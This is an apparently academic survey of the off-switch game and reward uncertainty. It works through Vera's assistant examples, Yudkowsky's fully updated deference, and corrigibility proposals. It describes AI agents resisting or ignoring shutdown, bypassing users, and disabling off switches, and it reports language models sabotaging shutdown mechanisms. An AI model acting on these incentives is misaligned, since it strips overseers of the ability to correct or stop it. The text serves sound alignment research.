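A correction is a human decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if corrections were unrelated to $U$. The first term offsets this loss to the extent that the human is more likely to allow better actions, which the slope $\pi'$ measures. The first term also grows with the robot's uncertainty.

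Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether a designer should make the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants, using a version of the game where the robot also sees a noisy signal of $U$. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Exaggerating the noise made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

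Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, consider the normal distribution and the Boltzmann formula unnatural in many cases and allow any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. Only five numbers then matter. Let $g$ be the probability that the action is good. Let $e_+$ be its average value if it is good and $-e_-$ its average value if it is bad. The human makes the right decision with probability $r_+$ about a good action and $r_-$ about a bad one. Waiting is better than acting at once if

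$$(1-g)\, r_-\, e_- > g\,(1-r_+)\, e_+.$$

(The printed condition has sign and subscript errors. This version follows from the expected values in the proof.) The left side is the harm the human prevents, and the right side is the benefit the human blocks by mistake. In Russell's hotel example, the two sides are $8r_-$ and $18(1-r_+)$. If Alice rejects every bad hotel but also 40% of the good ones, Rob should still ask, because 8 is more than 7.2. If she rejects half of the good ones, the right side rises to 9 and Rob should book without asking.

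When Rob is more confident that Alice would like the hotel, much rarer mistakes are enough to make asking her worse than booking at once. Neth returns to the case where the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, and supposes Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, whether or not she would like the hotel. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, compared with 40 for booking at once, so Rob should not ask if ε is above about 1.2%. Alice's answer could be misleading because Rob misheard it, or because she is lying or deceiving herself.

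This is compatible with Good's theorem because, as Neth points out, deferring is different from learning. An agent that defers has to do what the human decides. With ε at 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, whereas hearing Alice's answer and then choosing freely is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said.

An agent that acts on an imperfectly rational person's underlying preferences can do better than one that follows the person's orders, according to work by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cited in *The Veto Variable* (2026). But the agent has to know when this is the case. As Neth notes, the off-switch game was appealing because designers would not have to specify the right reward function. If people's signals can mislead, whether an agent defers depends on its prior over what they want, and the right prior is presumably just as hard to specify.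 When the reward is only partially identifiable, demonstrations cannot correct how that prior divides probability among reward functions in the same equivalence class.

### Three proposals for Vera

Suppose Vera's assistant, with posterior probabilities of 5/7 for A and 2/7 for B, could sign a lease on an expensive flat next to her office. She would never be late again. The lease is worth +10 if she minds being late (A) and −20 if she does not (B), and being switched off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

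$$\tfrac{5}{7} \times 10 + \tfrac{2}{7} \times (-20) = \tfrac{10}{7} \approx 1.4.$$

If Vera would press the switch under B but not under A, waiting is worth

$$\tfrac{5}{7} \times 10 + \tfrac{2}{7} \times 0 = \tfrac{50}{7} \approx 7.1.$$

The assistant should therefore ask, even though it could not have learned from ten years of watching her commute whether A or B was true. It should still ask if she sometimes makes mistakes. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.1, she wrongly rejects the lease 27% of the time under A and wrongly accepts it 12% of the time under B, but waiting is still worth 4.5. With β = 0.01, her answers are close to random and waiting is worth only 1.2, so the assistant should sign without asking.

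Now suppose that the payoffs are the same, but Vera is just as likely to press the switch under A as under B, perhaps because she rejects any message that arrives during a meeting. If she presses it with probability $q$, waiting is worth $(1-q) \times \tfrac{10}{7}$, which is never more than acting at once is worth. She would still be better off with the lease under only one of A and B, but her response gives no information about which is true.

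Finally, suppose the rent is lower, so the lease is worth +10 under A and +4 under B. Acting at once is worth 58/7, or about 8.3. A rational Vera would accept under either reward function, so waiting is worth the same. The assistant doesn't know what she wants, but nothing it could learn about A and B would change its decision.

| Value under A and B | When Vera presses the switch | Acting at once | Waiting |
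|---|---|---|---|
| +10 and −20 | Only under B | 10/7 | 50/7 |
| +10 and −20 | With probability $q$ under both | 10/7 | $(1-q) \times$ 10/7 |
| +10 and +4 | Never | 58/7 | 58/7 |

The assistant has a reason to defer only in the first row, where A and B disagree about the best action and Vera's response depends on which is true. If every candidate predicts the same response, her response, like the lightning, gives no evidence about which candidate is true. An agent therefore has no reason to defer to a person's behaviour because of ambiguity that no behaviour can resolve.

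The combination in the middle row cannot arise if Vera is rational and understands the proposal, because she would accept the lease under A and reject it under B, and her response would distinguish them. More generally, if a rational person who understands a proposal would respond to it in the same way under every candidate, the candidates agree on whether it is better than doing nothing. The person's response can leave decision-relevant ambiguity unresolved only if it doesn't depend on the proposal's value, or if the assistant doesn't know how it depends on that value.

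### When the signs may be reversed

An observer who doesn't know a person's planner cannot tell the correct pair $(p, R)$ from its negative, $(-p, -R)$, which describes someone who has the opposite goals and is as bad at pursuing them as the real person is good at pursuing theirs. Suppose a robot gives the first pair a probability $w$ of more than one half and the second the remaining $1 - w$. Let $U$ be the value of the action under $R$, and suppose the robot has the same beliefs about $U$ whichever pair is right. Under the reversed pair, the action is really worth $-U$, but the human behaves in exactly the same way and still allows it with probability $\pi(U)$. Waiting is therefore worth

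$$w\,\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] + (1-w)\,\mathbb{E}[-\pi(U)\,U] = (2w-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U].$$

In the same way, acting at once is worth $(2w-1)\,\mathbb{E}[U]$. Switching off is still worth zero. Subtracting the better alternative gives

$$\Delta_w = (2w-1)\,\Delta.$$

With Russell's original numbers, Rob gains 8 by asking Alice before booking the hotel. If Rob assigns the reversed pair a 10% probability, the gain falls to 6.4, and at 40% it falls to 1.6. If asking also reduces the gain by 2, Rob should stop asking once that probability is above 37.5%. At 50%, everything Rob could do has an expected value of zero. Above 50%, if Rob could hear Alice's answer and then choose freely, it would book the hotel only if she refused.

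The two pairs predict the same behaviour, so no behaviour, including pressing the switch, can change $w$. The uncertainty is therefore permanent, but it weakens deference instead of supporting it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that a more uncertain robot has a stronger incentive to preserve its off switch. This holds in their model because the robot knows how the human's decision depends on $U$.

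The indifferent planner, which is paired with a reward of zero, has a similar effect. If the robot assigns probability $w$ to the correct pair, $v$ to the reversed pair and the rest to the indifferent pair, the incentive is multiplied by $w - v$ as long as this is positive. Observing the person more doesn't help here either.

Wängberg and colleagues also model an irrational human as one who sometimes maximises the opposite of their utility function. But in their model this affects only the human's decision, not the robot's beliefs about the action's true value. If Alice makes the right decision with probability $r$, Rob gains $26r - 18$ by asking instead of booking at once, so he should stop asking when $r$ falls below about 69%. When the whole pair may be reversed, asking remains better until $w$ falls to 50%, because the possible reversal also makes booking at once less valuable.

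### Fully updated deference

The game ends after one decision, but an agent that stays on could keep learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that the chance to keep learning removes the agent's incentive to accept being switched off. *updated deference* sets out the argument with an AI that considers three goals possible. It starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers move towards the shutdown button, and concludes that the right goal must be the second or the third.

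Suppose the AI scores 1 if it pursues the right goal and 0 if it pursues the wrong one. If the two remaining goals are equally likely, picking one scores 0.5 on average. If the programmers would score 0.7 on their own whichever goal is right, the AI does better by letting them shut it down. The hope is that reward uncertainty will give an AI this reason to defer, which doesn't require the programmers to be as capable as the AI.

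However, the AI may also be able to avoid shutdown, gather evidence until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal. If learning reduces the payoff only slightly, this option is worth almost 1, so the AI prefers it to shutdown. Once the AI has learned everything it can, it has "fully updated" and no longer has a reason to defer. Because it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now.

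Designers could try to block this option by making the AI believe that it can never find out which goal is right. Yudkowsky replies that this undermines the reason for deferring. If the programmers do well because they would act differently under each goal, the AI can learn the goal by watching them. If they would do the same thing under both goals and still score 0.7, some outcome is fairly good under both, and a more capable AI could probably find a better one.

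If no possible observation bears on the remaining uncertainty, the AI averages over the goals that remain and behaves as if the average were its fixed goal. In this case, Yudkowsky's argument applies to the uncertainty that partial identifiability leaves in the posterior however much data the AI gets. The AI will also resist attempts to change its prior, for the same reason that an agent with a fixed goal resists attempts to change the goal.

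A comment on the post points out that people who shut an AI down would probably build an improved version and use its help rather than continue without an AI, so shutdown may be worth much more than 0.7. This makes deferring more attractive, but only if the AI expects the new version to serve the right goal better than it could itself.

### Is the prior to blame?

Defenders of reward uncertainty reply that the failure comes from a bad prior or a wrong model of people. Suppose the true reward function is among the candidates and the AI correctly understands how people's behaviour depends on what they want. If it still expects to do better for people by staying on, it is probably right, and switching it off would be a mistake. A comment on Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022) similarly argues that even an irrational human causes little trouble as long as the AI knows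 exactly how the human is irrational.

In an exchange published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Russell objected that Yudkowsky's argument seemed to require an AI completely certain of a very bad goal, which could happen only if the designers had given every other goal zero probability. He said an AI with a weak prior would converge gradually, and in the meantime it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He argued that even if the prior excluded the true utility function but included one that was 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of the value available to them, probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

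Yudkowsky answered that an AI does not need to be certain to stop exploring, because it stops when it expects to find no further evidence worth gathering. His concern is that, for any rule anyone knows how to write down, the average of the goals that remain at that point will be far from what people value, and maximising it would be disastrous. The 99.9% figure assumes that maximising the AI's final utility function would have similar consequences to maximising the true one, which is the point in dispute. According to Astral Codex Ten, the crux seems to be whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want that nobody could correct.

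Under partial identifiability, an agent can make a serious mistake even when the true reward function is among its candidates. Vera's assistant never excluded B, but if B is true and the assistant cannot ask her, it will sign the lease, for a loss of 20. No amount of data about her commute would have prevented this. Russell's cautious AI avoids the mistake by asking, provided that her answer depends on which reward function is true and that the AI knows how to interpret it.

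The second condition is harder to meet. *The Veto Variable* calls treating people's decisions as an informative signal "itself an engineering commitment", because behaviour alone cannot reveal both what people want and how rational they are. Blaming the prior is therefore correct, but it doesn't tell designers how to get a good one. An AI with the wrong assumptions about people's mistakes could see someone press the switch, attribute it to a bias, and carry on.

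Christiano, who posed the easy goal inference problem, thinks fully updated deference is a good argument about the limit of unlimited data. Even if an agent is uncertain about its goal, its designers still have to find a learning procedure that gives the right answer in that limit, and the easy goal inference problem is the central difficulty in doing so. Christiano grants that uncertainty could still be useful if the limit is far away, or if someone solves the other difficulties of learning what people value.

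Christiano understands Russell to think that the problem may well be hard in the limit, but that cognitive science might keep up with progress in AI. At each stage, people would then have a good enough model of human behaviour to be happy with what an AI infers from it. Christiano finds this mostly plausible if the approach only has to last for a short time, or if AI systems do much of the cognitive science. An AI's goals would then be safe to act on for a time, but the AI wouldn't have a lasting reason to accept correction.

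### New situations

An agent can still have a reason to defer if it keeps facing decisions that its earlier data do not settle. Successor redistribution creates many such decisions. For example, when the bus became unreliable, it began to matter whether Vera minded being late, and her response to a proposal could then settle that question. A new job or railway line could raise similar questions about other parts of her reward function.

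But each answer removes some of the assistant's uncertainty. Once Vera's answer has made it clear that B is true, the assistant has no more reason to ask about lateness. If the unknown reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, Amin, Jiang and Singh's bound on serious mistakes implies that a suitable learner would eventually stop surprising her, whatever tasks came up. Deference then lasts only as long as new features keep turning up or her preferences keep changing.

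An agent could also allow for the possibility that its list of candidates is incomplete. If it was nearly certain that Vera would welcome a proposal and she objected in alarm, it could look for an explanation it had not considered. This would help if the existing candidates made the objection very surprising, but not if one of them easily explained it, for example as a known bias of hers.

New situations also give an agent a reason to stay on. Freedman and Gleave extended the off-switch game to many rounds and several possible actions. In their 100-round example, the robot proposes an action in the first round, and a rational human tells it to switch off. The robot correctly infers that this action would be harmful, but it has 99 rounds left in which to propose another. It loses nothing by waiting, so it does better to ignore the instruction as long as some other action might be worthwhile.

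The robot in this example accepts the human's verdict on the action but not the instruction to shut down. Freedman and Gleave restored deference by adding a third response, "wait", which rejects the current proposal without ending the game. If a rational human could have told the robot to wait but told it to switch off instead, they must see nothing useful for it to do, so the robot has no reason to refuse. This again depends on the robot trusting the human's judgement. Freedman and Gleave argue that people make more mistakes when they evaluate long, complicated plans, which gives the robot more reason to disregard the instruction.

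Freedman and Gleave defend such agents by noting that, in their examples, the ones that refuse to switch off typically pause or seek more information, and are unlikely to take the action the human has just rejected. In the exchange with Yudkowsky, Russell similarly asked what the problem would be if an AI merely kept observing. He added that this would be acceptable only if observing were guaranteed to be harmless, since an AI might use scarce resources or block a railway line while it watches. Yudkowsky's objection is about what happens once the AI has learned all it can and acts on that knowledge.

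### Facts that only the human knows

People also know things about the world that an agent doesn't, and this can justify deference even when the agent knows exactly what they want. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study a version of the game in which the human and the assistant each see only part of the situation. In one example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant has received code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations of operating system version and code version are equally likely, and running the code has the following values.

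| Operating system | Code written for 1.0 | Code written for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should allow the code on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average, and block it on version 1.0, where it is worth −1. This gives an overall average of 1. The pair can do better if the assistant runs code written for 1.0 without asking and asks only about code written for 2.0. The average is then

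$$\tfrac{1}{4}(3 - 1 + 0 + 5) = \tfrac{7}{4}.$$

The best assistant therefore sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational user, because it knows something the user doesn't. If it could tell the user which code it had, the user could allow only the two good combinations. Always asking would then be worth 2, the highest possible value.

Garber and colleagues proved in general that the assistant can always defer without losing value if its observations contain nothing relevant that the human doesn't already know. At the other extreme, it never needs to defer if the human's observations add nothing to its own. In the original game the human's private knowledge is about preferences, but private knowledge of a fact such as the computer's version has the same effect. Such facts can give the assistant a lasting reason to defer because new ones keep arising. For example, Vera might learn this morning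 that a meeting has moved, which the assistant couldn't learn from any record of her past commutes.

Between the extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues describe a variant with three versions of the operating system, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. When the user sees only the first digit, the best assistant always asks, and the average value is 1. When the user sees the full version number, the best assistant runs one of its two types of code without asking, and the average rises to 4/3. It asks only about the other type, because the user can now make finer distinctions about that type.

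Limited communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which adding one message to the set the assistant can send changes its best policy from always asking to almost never asking. For these results, they assume that asking carries no penalty, that the human is rational and that the game lasts one round, and they leave open how often such cases arise in practice. The results do show that deference depends on whether the assistant or the human knows more about the decision. An assistant with access to Vera's calendar, messages and location would have fewer reasons to ask her.

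*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) aims to secure deference in the partially observable game by making deference a separate objective that outranks the agent's task, rather than by relying on the agent's uncertainty.

### The cost of asking

If learning takes a lot of resources, an agent may never fully update. The agent then remains uncertain, but it may still not ask a person, because questions also take up that person's attention. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether it should switch off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would rarely do anything unwelcome, but it would be so annoying that it was practically useless. The best robot therefore takes some actions without asking, even though it is unsure of their value.

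Asking Vera about the lease gains 40/7, or about 5.7, so the assistant should ask if interrupting her loses less than that. If both payoffs were a thousand times smaller, +0.01 and −0.02, asking would gain less than 0.006. If interrupting her lost 0.01, the assistant would do better to act on its average and remain uncertain.

Whether an agent defers also depends on how easy it is to ask the human compared with finding out in other ways. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that, in their model, the robot can learn about the human's preferences only from whether the human presses the switch. If there are other sources, the robot may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself. For example, if the assistant could find out from Vera's old messages whether she minds being late, it would not need to leave the decision about the lease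 to her.

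## Other ways of deciding under the remaining ambiguity

When Vera's response carries no information about whether A or B is true, an assistant that averages over A and B signs the lease without asking her. Other decision rules use the same candidates without averaging over them, and some stop the assistant from signing.

Suppose Vera rejects every message that arrives during a meeting and approves all other messages unread. She is in meetings 60% of the time, and the assistant doesn't know when. The lease is worth +10 under A and −20 under B, as before, so asking her is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 under A and 0.4 × (−20) = −8 under B.

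| Option | Value under A | Value under B | Average | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign at once | +10 | −20 | 1.4 | −20 | 20 |
| Ask and wait | +4 | −8 | 0.6 | −8 | 8 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The *worst-case* rule picks the option whose lowest value is highest. Under this rule, the assistant switches itself off.

An option's regret under a candidate is how far it falls short of the best option under that candidate. *Minimax regret* picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Under this rule the assistant asks Vera, even though she knows nothing useful. Asking helps because her meetings make the outcome random, which splits the risk between signing and not signing. If she were in meetings only 40% of the time, asking would have a largest regret of 12, and the assistant would switch itself off. The assistant could do better than asking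 Vera by randomizing itself. If it signed with probability one third, its expected regret would be 6.7 under either candidate.

Under the *dominance* rule, an agent prefers one option to another only if it is at least as good under every candidate and better under at least one. The rule comes from the theory of incomplete preferences. In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley proposed a rule of this kind for people who cannot settle on a single set of probabilities. Similarly, in 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that someone who satisfies the other axioms of expected utility but cannot rank every pair of options behaves as if they had a set of utility functions and preferred one option to another only when no function in the set ranked it lower.

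In the table, no option dominates any other, so the rule doesn't select one. Bewley handled such cases with *inertia*, which means keeping the status quo unless another option dominates it. If the status quo is that Vera has no lease, the assistant doesn't sign. But if someone has already arranged for the lease to start on Monday, the assistant lets it start, even though the payoffs are the same.

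When Vera's response does carry information, the assistant should still ask under minimax regret, but what it should do under the other three rules can change. If she is rational, asking is worth +10 under A and 0 under B. If she makes Boltzmann mistakes with β = 0.1, asking is worth +7.3 under A and −2.4 under B.

| Rule | Response unrelated to the lease | Vera is rational | Vera makes mistakes |
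|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Sign | Ask | Ask |
| Worst case | Switch off | Ask or switch off | Switch off |
| Minimax regret | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Dominance | No verdict | Ask | No verdict |

If Vera is rational, asking dominates both alternatives, so the assistant has a reason to defer that doesn't depend on its prior. Averaging can't provide such a reason. If there is a small chance that Vera makes a mistake, asking no longer dominates, and the worst-case rule makes the assistant switch itself off instead of asking, because she might approve a lease that is bad for her.

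### Caution and deference

*Caution* means preferring a safe default, whereas deference means following the human's decision. They are easy to confuse because they lead to the same action when the human wants the agent to stop and stopping is safe.

A worst-case assistant may refuse an order to act. If Vera tells it to sign the lease, but B remains possible because her order could be a mistake, signing could still be worth as little as −20, so the assistant does nothing. It may also refuse an order to stop. If it is halfway through moving her furniture, and abandoning the job would be worth −30 under one candidate while finishing is never worse than −20, it ignores the off switch and finishes.

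A similar exception appears in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which proposes a robot whose goal is to preserve people's power to achieve their own goals. The robot would probably allow people to pause it, unless it thought the pause would take too much power away from those who rely on it. It would also ask people to confirm their commands. It asks more often as people make more mistakes, but only up to a point. Beyond that, it asks less often because people become more likely to reject a correct command by accident.

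### Experiments with cautious reward learning

Pure worst-case planning can be absurdly cautious. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, give the example of a robot that avoids a patch of red flooring because it could be lava. They propose a compromise that maximises

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi,R)] + (1-\lambda)\, \text{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,R)],$$

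where $\psi(\pi,R)$ measures how well policy π does under reward function $R$. CVaR, the *conditional value at risk*, is the average over the worst outcomes. With α = 0.95, these are the worst 5% of the posterior. Setting λ = 1 gives the ordinary average, and λ = 0 considers only the bad cases.

In Vera's lease, B has a probability of 2/7, so it fills the entire worst 5% and the CVaR of signing is −20. The assistant signs without asking only if λ is above 93%. If the prior had led to a probability of 1% for B, the CVaR would be +4 and the assistant would sign for any λ. This kind of caution therefore depends on how the prior divides probability within the class.

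In one experiment by Brown and colleagues, a factory machine ages through four states. Replacing its parts is expensive, while neglecting it is cheap on average but occasionally very costly. The experiment used 2,000 reward functions drawn from the prior and set α to 0.99. The policy that maximised the average never replaced any parts. The policy with λ = 0 sometimes replaced them in the second and third states and always in the fourth.

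Another experiment used a single demonstration, in which someone crossed white squares and avoided red ones on the way to an exit. The demonstration did not show how bad the red squares were, or whether to cross them on a shortcut from another corner. The policy that maximised average return over 2,000 reward functions from the posterior took the shortcut. With λ = 0 and α = 0.95, the policy avoided red completely when the researchers measured performance relative to the demonstrator's, but crossed one red square when they used the return itself, because the white squares might carry penalties too.

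Brown and colleagues report that both versions clearly outperformed an earlier method that ignored risk and another that planned for the worst case. They scored all the methods on the same posterior that their own method optimises, so this result is less surprising than it would have been if they had used a known true reward.

Measuring an agent's performance relative to the demonstrator makes their past behaviour the default. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) explains that the agent then imitates the demonstrator where the reward is uncertain and tries to do better where the posterior leaves little uncertainty. This caution is sensible, but an agent that copies what Vera did last year is not necessarily obeying her today.

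Lazzati and Metelli choose the answer with the smallest worst-case loss over all the reward functions that fit the data, without using probabilities. For planning, this loss is the regret. In their illustration, a simulated driver gets different rewards for reaching a ball, a square and a triangle on a three-lane road. The task is to estimate how much more she values always steering right than always steering left. The true difference was 0.39, but the six pieces of feedback were consistent with any value from −0.62 to 1.02.

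The algorithm chose the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. An arbitrary reward function that fits the feedback could be wrong by as much as 1.64. Any midpoint halves the worst-case error in this way, so the 0.82 bound is the more useful output. It is large enough for a user to see that the feedback did not even settle which way Alice would rather steer.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) minimises the maximum regret over environments instead of over reward functions. A mouse learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in only 1% of the mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner gets almost the maximum average reward. An adversary that picks the mazes with the most regret would keep choosing ones with the cheese elsewhere until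 the mouse learned to go to the cheese.

They proved that training for average performance can leave such a mistake in place when the mazes that reveal it are rare enough, while a policy that comes close to minimising the largest regret does nearly as well as possible in every maze. In their experiments, regret-based training was more robust but still sometimes produced the wrong goal. The method also requires a reliable reward signal in the rare mazes. It could stop an agent from confusing two goals when someone can supply the right reward, but Vera's assistant cannot use it to find out whether A or B is right.

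### Paralysis, scale and defaults

The most serious problem arises when the person's planner is unknown, because the candidates then include both a reward function $R$ and its negative. Whenever $R$ favours one option over another, −$R$ favours the other one, so neither option dominates. If values are measured relative to switching off, an option worth $v$ under $R$ has a lowest value of −|$v$| across the two, so no option beats switching off by this measure. Minimax regret doesn't solve the problem either, because Armstrong and Mindermann's bound limits how far any policy can reduce the largest regret.

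An agent that plans for the worst case would switch itself off rather than ask Vera, because nothing she does can rule out −$R$. Designers have to exclude −$R$ by making an assumption about people, whichever of these rules the agent follows.

Paralysis can also occur when the planner is known. Skalse and colleagues' theorem on new transition probabilities implies that some candidate always makes an action disastrous if the change affects that action. An agent that considered every candidate would therefore stop acting as soon as the bus became less reliable, unless someone limited the size of the rewards.

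Minimax regret, like averaging, is sensitive to scale. In the first table, halving every reward under A makes the assistant switch itself off instead of asking, and multiplying them by ten makes it sign. If the data don't constrain the scale at all, both signing and switching off can have unlimited regret.

Potential shaping can change the worst-case rule's choice, though not the choice made by averaging. For example, shaping can lower the value of every option under A by 50 without changing how A ranks them. Signing is then worth −40 under A and switching off −50, so signing has the highest worst-case value and the assistant signs. Measuring every option relative to a fixed default, such as being switched off, removes the problem, but the decision can then depend on which default is used. Scale and shaping don't affect dominance, because it compares options only under the same candidate.

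### Rival hypotheses or several values

So far we have treated A and B as hypotheses, only one of which is true. It then makes sense to give them probabilities, average them and look for evidence. The assistant defers to Vera only as long as her response could still help it determine which one is true.

But the two functions could also represent different things that Vera values. Suppose the lease is worth +10 for her career and −20 for her savings, and there is no rate at which she would trade one for the other. Then both numbers are correct. Averaging them would require weights that don't exist, so no evidence could reveal them.

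Behaviour can offer some evidence of which reading is right. If Vera is torn between two jobs because they are equally good, a slightly higher salary for one should decide her choice. If she still cannot choose, the jobs may be incomparable. However, a small raise would also have little effect on someone who chooses very noisily.

Dominance permits the assistant to leave the decision to Vera, but it equally permits the assistant to sign, so a gap between values doesn't guarantee lasting deference, even though the gap can last forever. To require deference, designers would have to add a principle that the person whose values conflict should decide between them. That principle is plausible, and with it the assistant would keep deferring however much it learned. But it would also keep interrupting Vera, since most decisions involve some conflict between values.

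### The off-switch game with messages

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, study single and multiple utilities. In a *signalling game*, one player has private information and sends a message, and the other acts on the message. Here the human knows how much she likes different risotto recipes, and her message is a list of preferences, such as 6.5 units of butter over 3.5. The robot uses the list to infer her utility function. It can then cook a new recipe at once, keep the old one, or propose the new one and let her allow it or switch the robot off.

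The robot represents its beliefs with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions. Let δ be the expected advantage of the new recipe over the old one, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of the robot's beliefs about that advantage. When the human chooses, independent noise with standard deviation σ affects how she values each recipe. Rearranging the paper's expected payoffs gives the gain from deferring:

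$$\Delta = \frac{s^2}{S}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{S}\right) - |\delta|\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\delta|}{S}\right), \qquad S = \sqrt{s^2 + 2\sigma^2},$$

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the cumulative probability. As in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the first term is the benefit of the human's knowledge and the second is the loss from overriding the robot's best guess. If δ = 1 and σ = 1, deferring gains 0.26 when $s$ = 2 and loses 0.09 when $s$ = 1.

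Benavoli and colleagues proved the following results for one utility function and for several.

| Human | Robot's beliefs | One utility function | Several utility functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Certain | Deferring is never worse | Deferring is never dominated |
| Makes mistakes | Certain | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is always dominated |
| Rational | Uncertain | Deferring is always optimal | Deferring is never dominated |
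| Makes mistakes | Uncertain | Deferring is optimal if Δ is at least zero | It depends on the case |

The last column covers only cases where one recipe is better than the other on every utility function, so its similarity to the column before it is less reassuring than it looks. When the functions disagree, as they do about Vera's lease, Benavoli and colleagues say the robot is undecided. They expect the robot to defer more often with several functions, because these are harder to estimate, but they don't prove this.

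They also consider a human who reports that she cannot tell two recipes apart when their values differ by less than some threshold. The main conclusion is the same. If the human is not fully rational, deferring is optimal in general only if the robot is uncertain. If sending messages lowers the payoff, a robot that is certain never defers, even to a rational human. The human normally has no reason to lie, since both players want the same outcome. The exception is a single round in which she knows that noise will make her choose wrongly, because a misleading message could then offset the error.

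In a simulation, Benavoli and colleagues drew a random utility function in each of 1,000 runs and gave the robots 30 noisy preferences (σ = 1). One robot used only the most probable utility function, as a standard neural network would, and never deferred. Three others kept an estimate of their uncertainty, using different approximations to the posterior, and sometimes deferred. These three differed little, though the one with the most accurate posterior came closest to the optimal decisions.

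The point-estimate robot's result follows directly from the formula, because when $s = 0$ the first term vanishes and any chance of a mistake makes the gain negative. So the simulation illustrates the theorem more than it tests it. The simulation also counts keeping the old recipe as a failure to defer, although that is usually the cautious choice.

More importantly, much of the other robots' uncertainty came from having only 30 preferences. If the robot knows σ, enough comparisons of the two recipes would reveal the difference in their values, and as $s$ approached zero, the robot would stop deferring to a human who makes mistakes. Keeping track of uncertainty prevents premature confidence, but here it doesn't give the robot a lasting reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues also assume that both players know the robot's prior and that it is correct, which they consider unlikely in practice.

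A follow-up paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), links incomparable values to deference. It proves that a person forced to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to the robot, because she may choose differently each time. Developers who collect comparisons of language-model answers usually force such choices. A robot that mistakes conflicting values for errors has less reason to defer, so letting people answer "I can't compare these" could make its model of them more accurate and make it defer more.

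### Building deference into the goal

Designers could also make deference part of the goal, so that it doesn't depend on what the agent is unsure about. Benavoli and colleagues suggest giving a shutdown instruction *lexical priority* over the task, so that no gain in the task, however large, can justify ignoring it. They cite experiments in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks.

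Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, turns an existing goal into one that accepts shutdown and other changes to the goal. The agent first gets a free option to reject any such update. This removes its incentive to spend resources on avoiding updates in other ways. The agent then predicts the long-run value $Q_G(s, a_0)$ that an action would have under the original goal $G$ if it rejected all updates. It receives this prediction as its reward whether or not it rejects them, plus a small bonus δ for accepting:

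$$R_C(s, a_i, s') = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta\,\mathbb{1}(i = 1),$$

where $i$ is 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it rejects them. The new discount factor is zero, so the agent has no stake in whether it keeps its goal for later steps.

Suppose a task is worth 10, disabling the off switch subtracts 1, the bonus is 0.5, and the human will certainly try to stop the agent.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
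|---|---|---|
| Work and reject shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Work and accept shutdown | 0 | 10.5 |
| Disable the switch and reject shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the switch and accept shutdown | 9 | 9.5 |

Hudson proved that the transformed goal gives the agent no incentive to sacrifice anything it values to avoid an update, and that the agent performs as well as before until an update arrives. The proof covers goals that place no value on preventing updates for its own sake. The agent may still block updates if doing so requires no sacrifice, so disabling the off switch has to require one.

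In one of Hudson's experiments, an agent had to cross a tile that triggered a legitimate shutdown signal 90% of the time. Over 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% of tests in one environment and 92% in another. Agents trained in four other ways accepted it in less than 10%. Agents trained in one of these ways could not reject shutdown, but in the second environment they usually pressed a button that disabled the signal. Agents trained in another way got a bonus of 128 for accepting shutdown and only 32 for reaching their destination, so their low rate probably reflects a failure of training rather than of incentives. In a second experiment, agents collected fruit and could receive a new goal. When fruit was plentiful, agents trained with a large bonus accepted 96% of updates, compared with 98% for agents with the transformed goal.

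These were small grid worlds, and Hudson acknowledges that an agent could do permanent damage before anyone updates it. If Vera's assistant had the average of A and B as its original goal, the transformed version would still sign the lease without asking. It would defer to her if she then switched it off, but the lease would already be signed.

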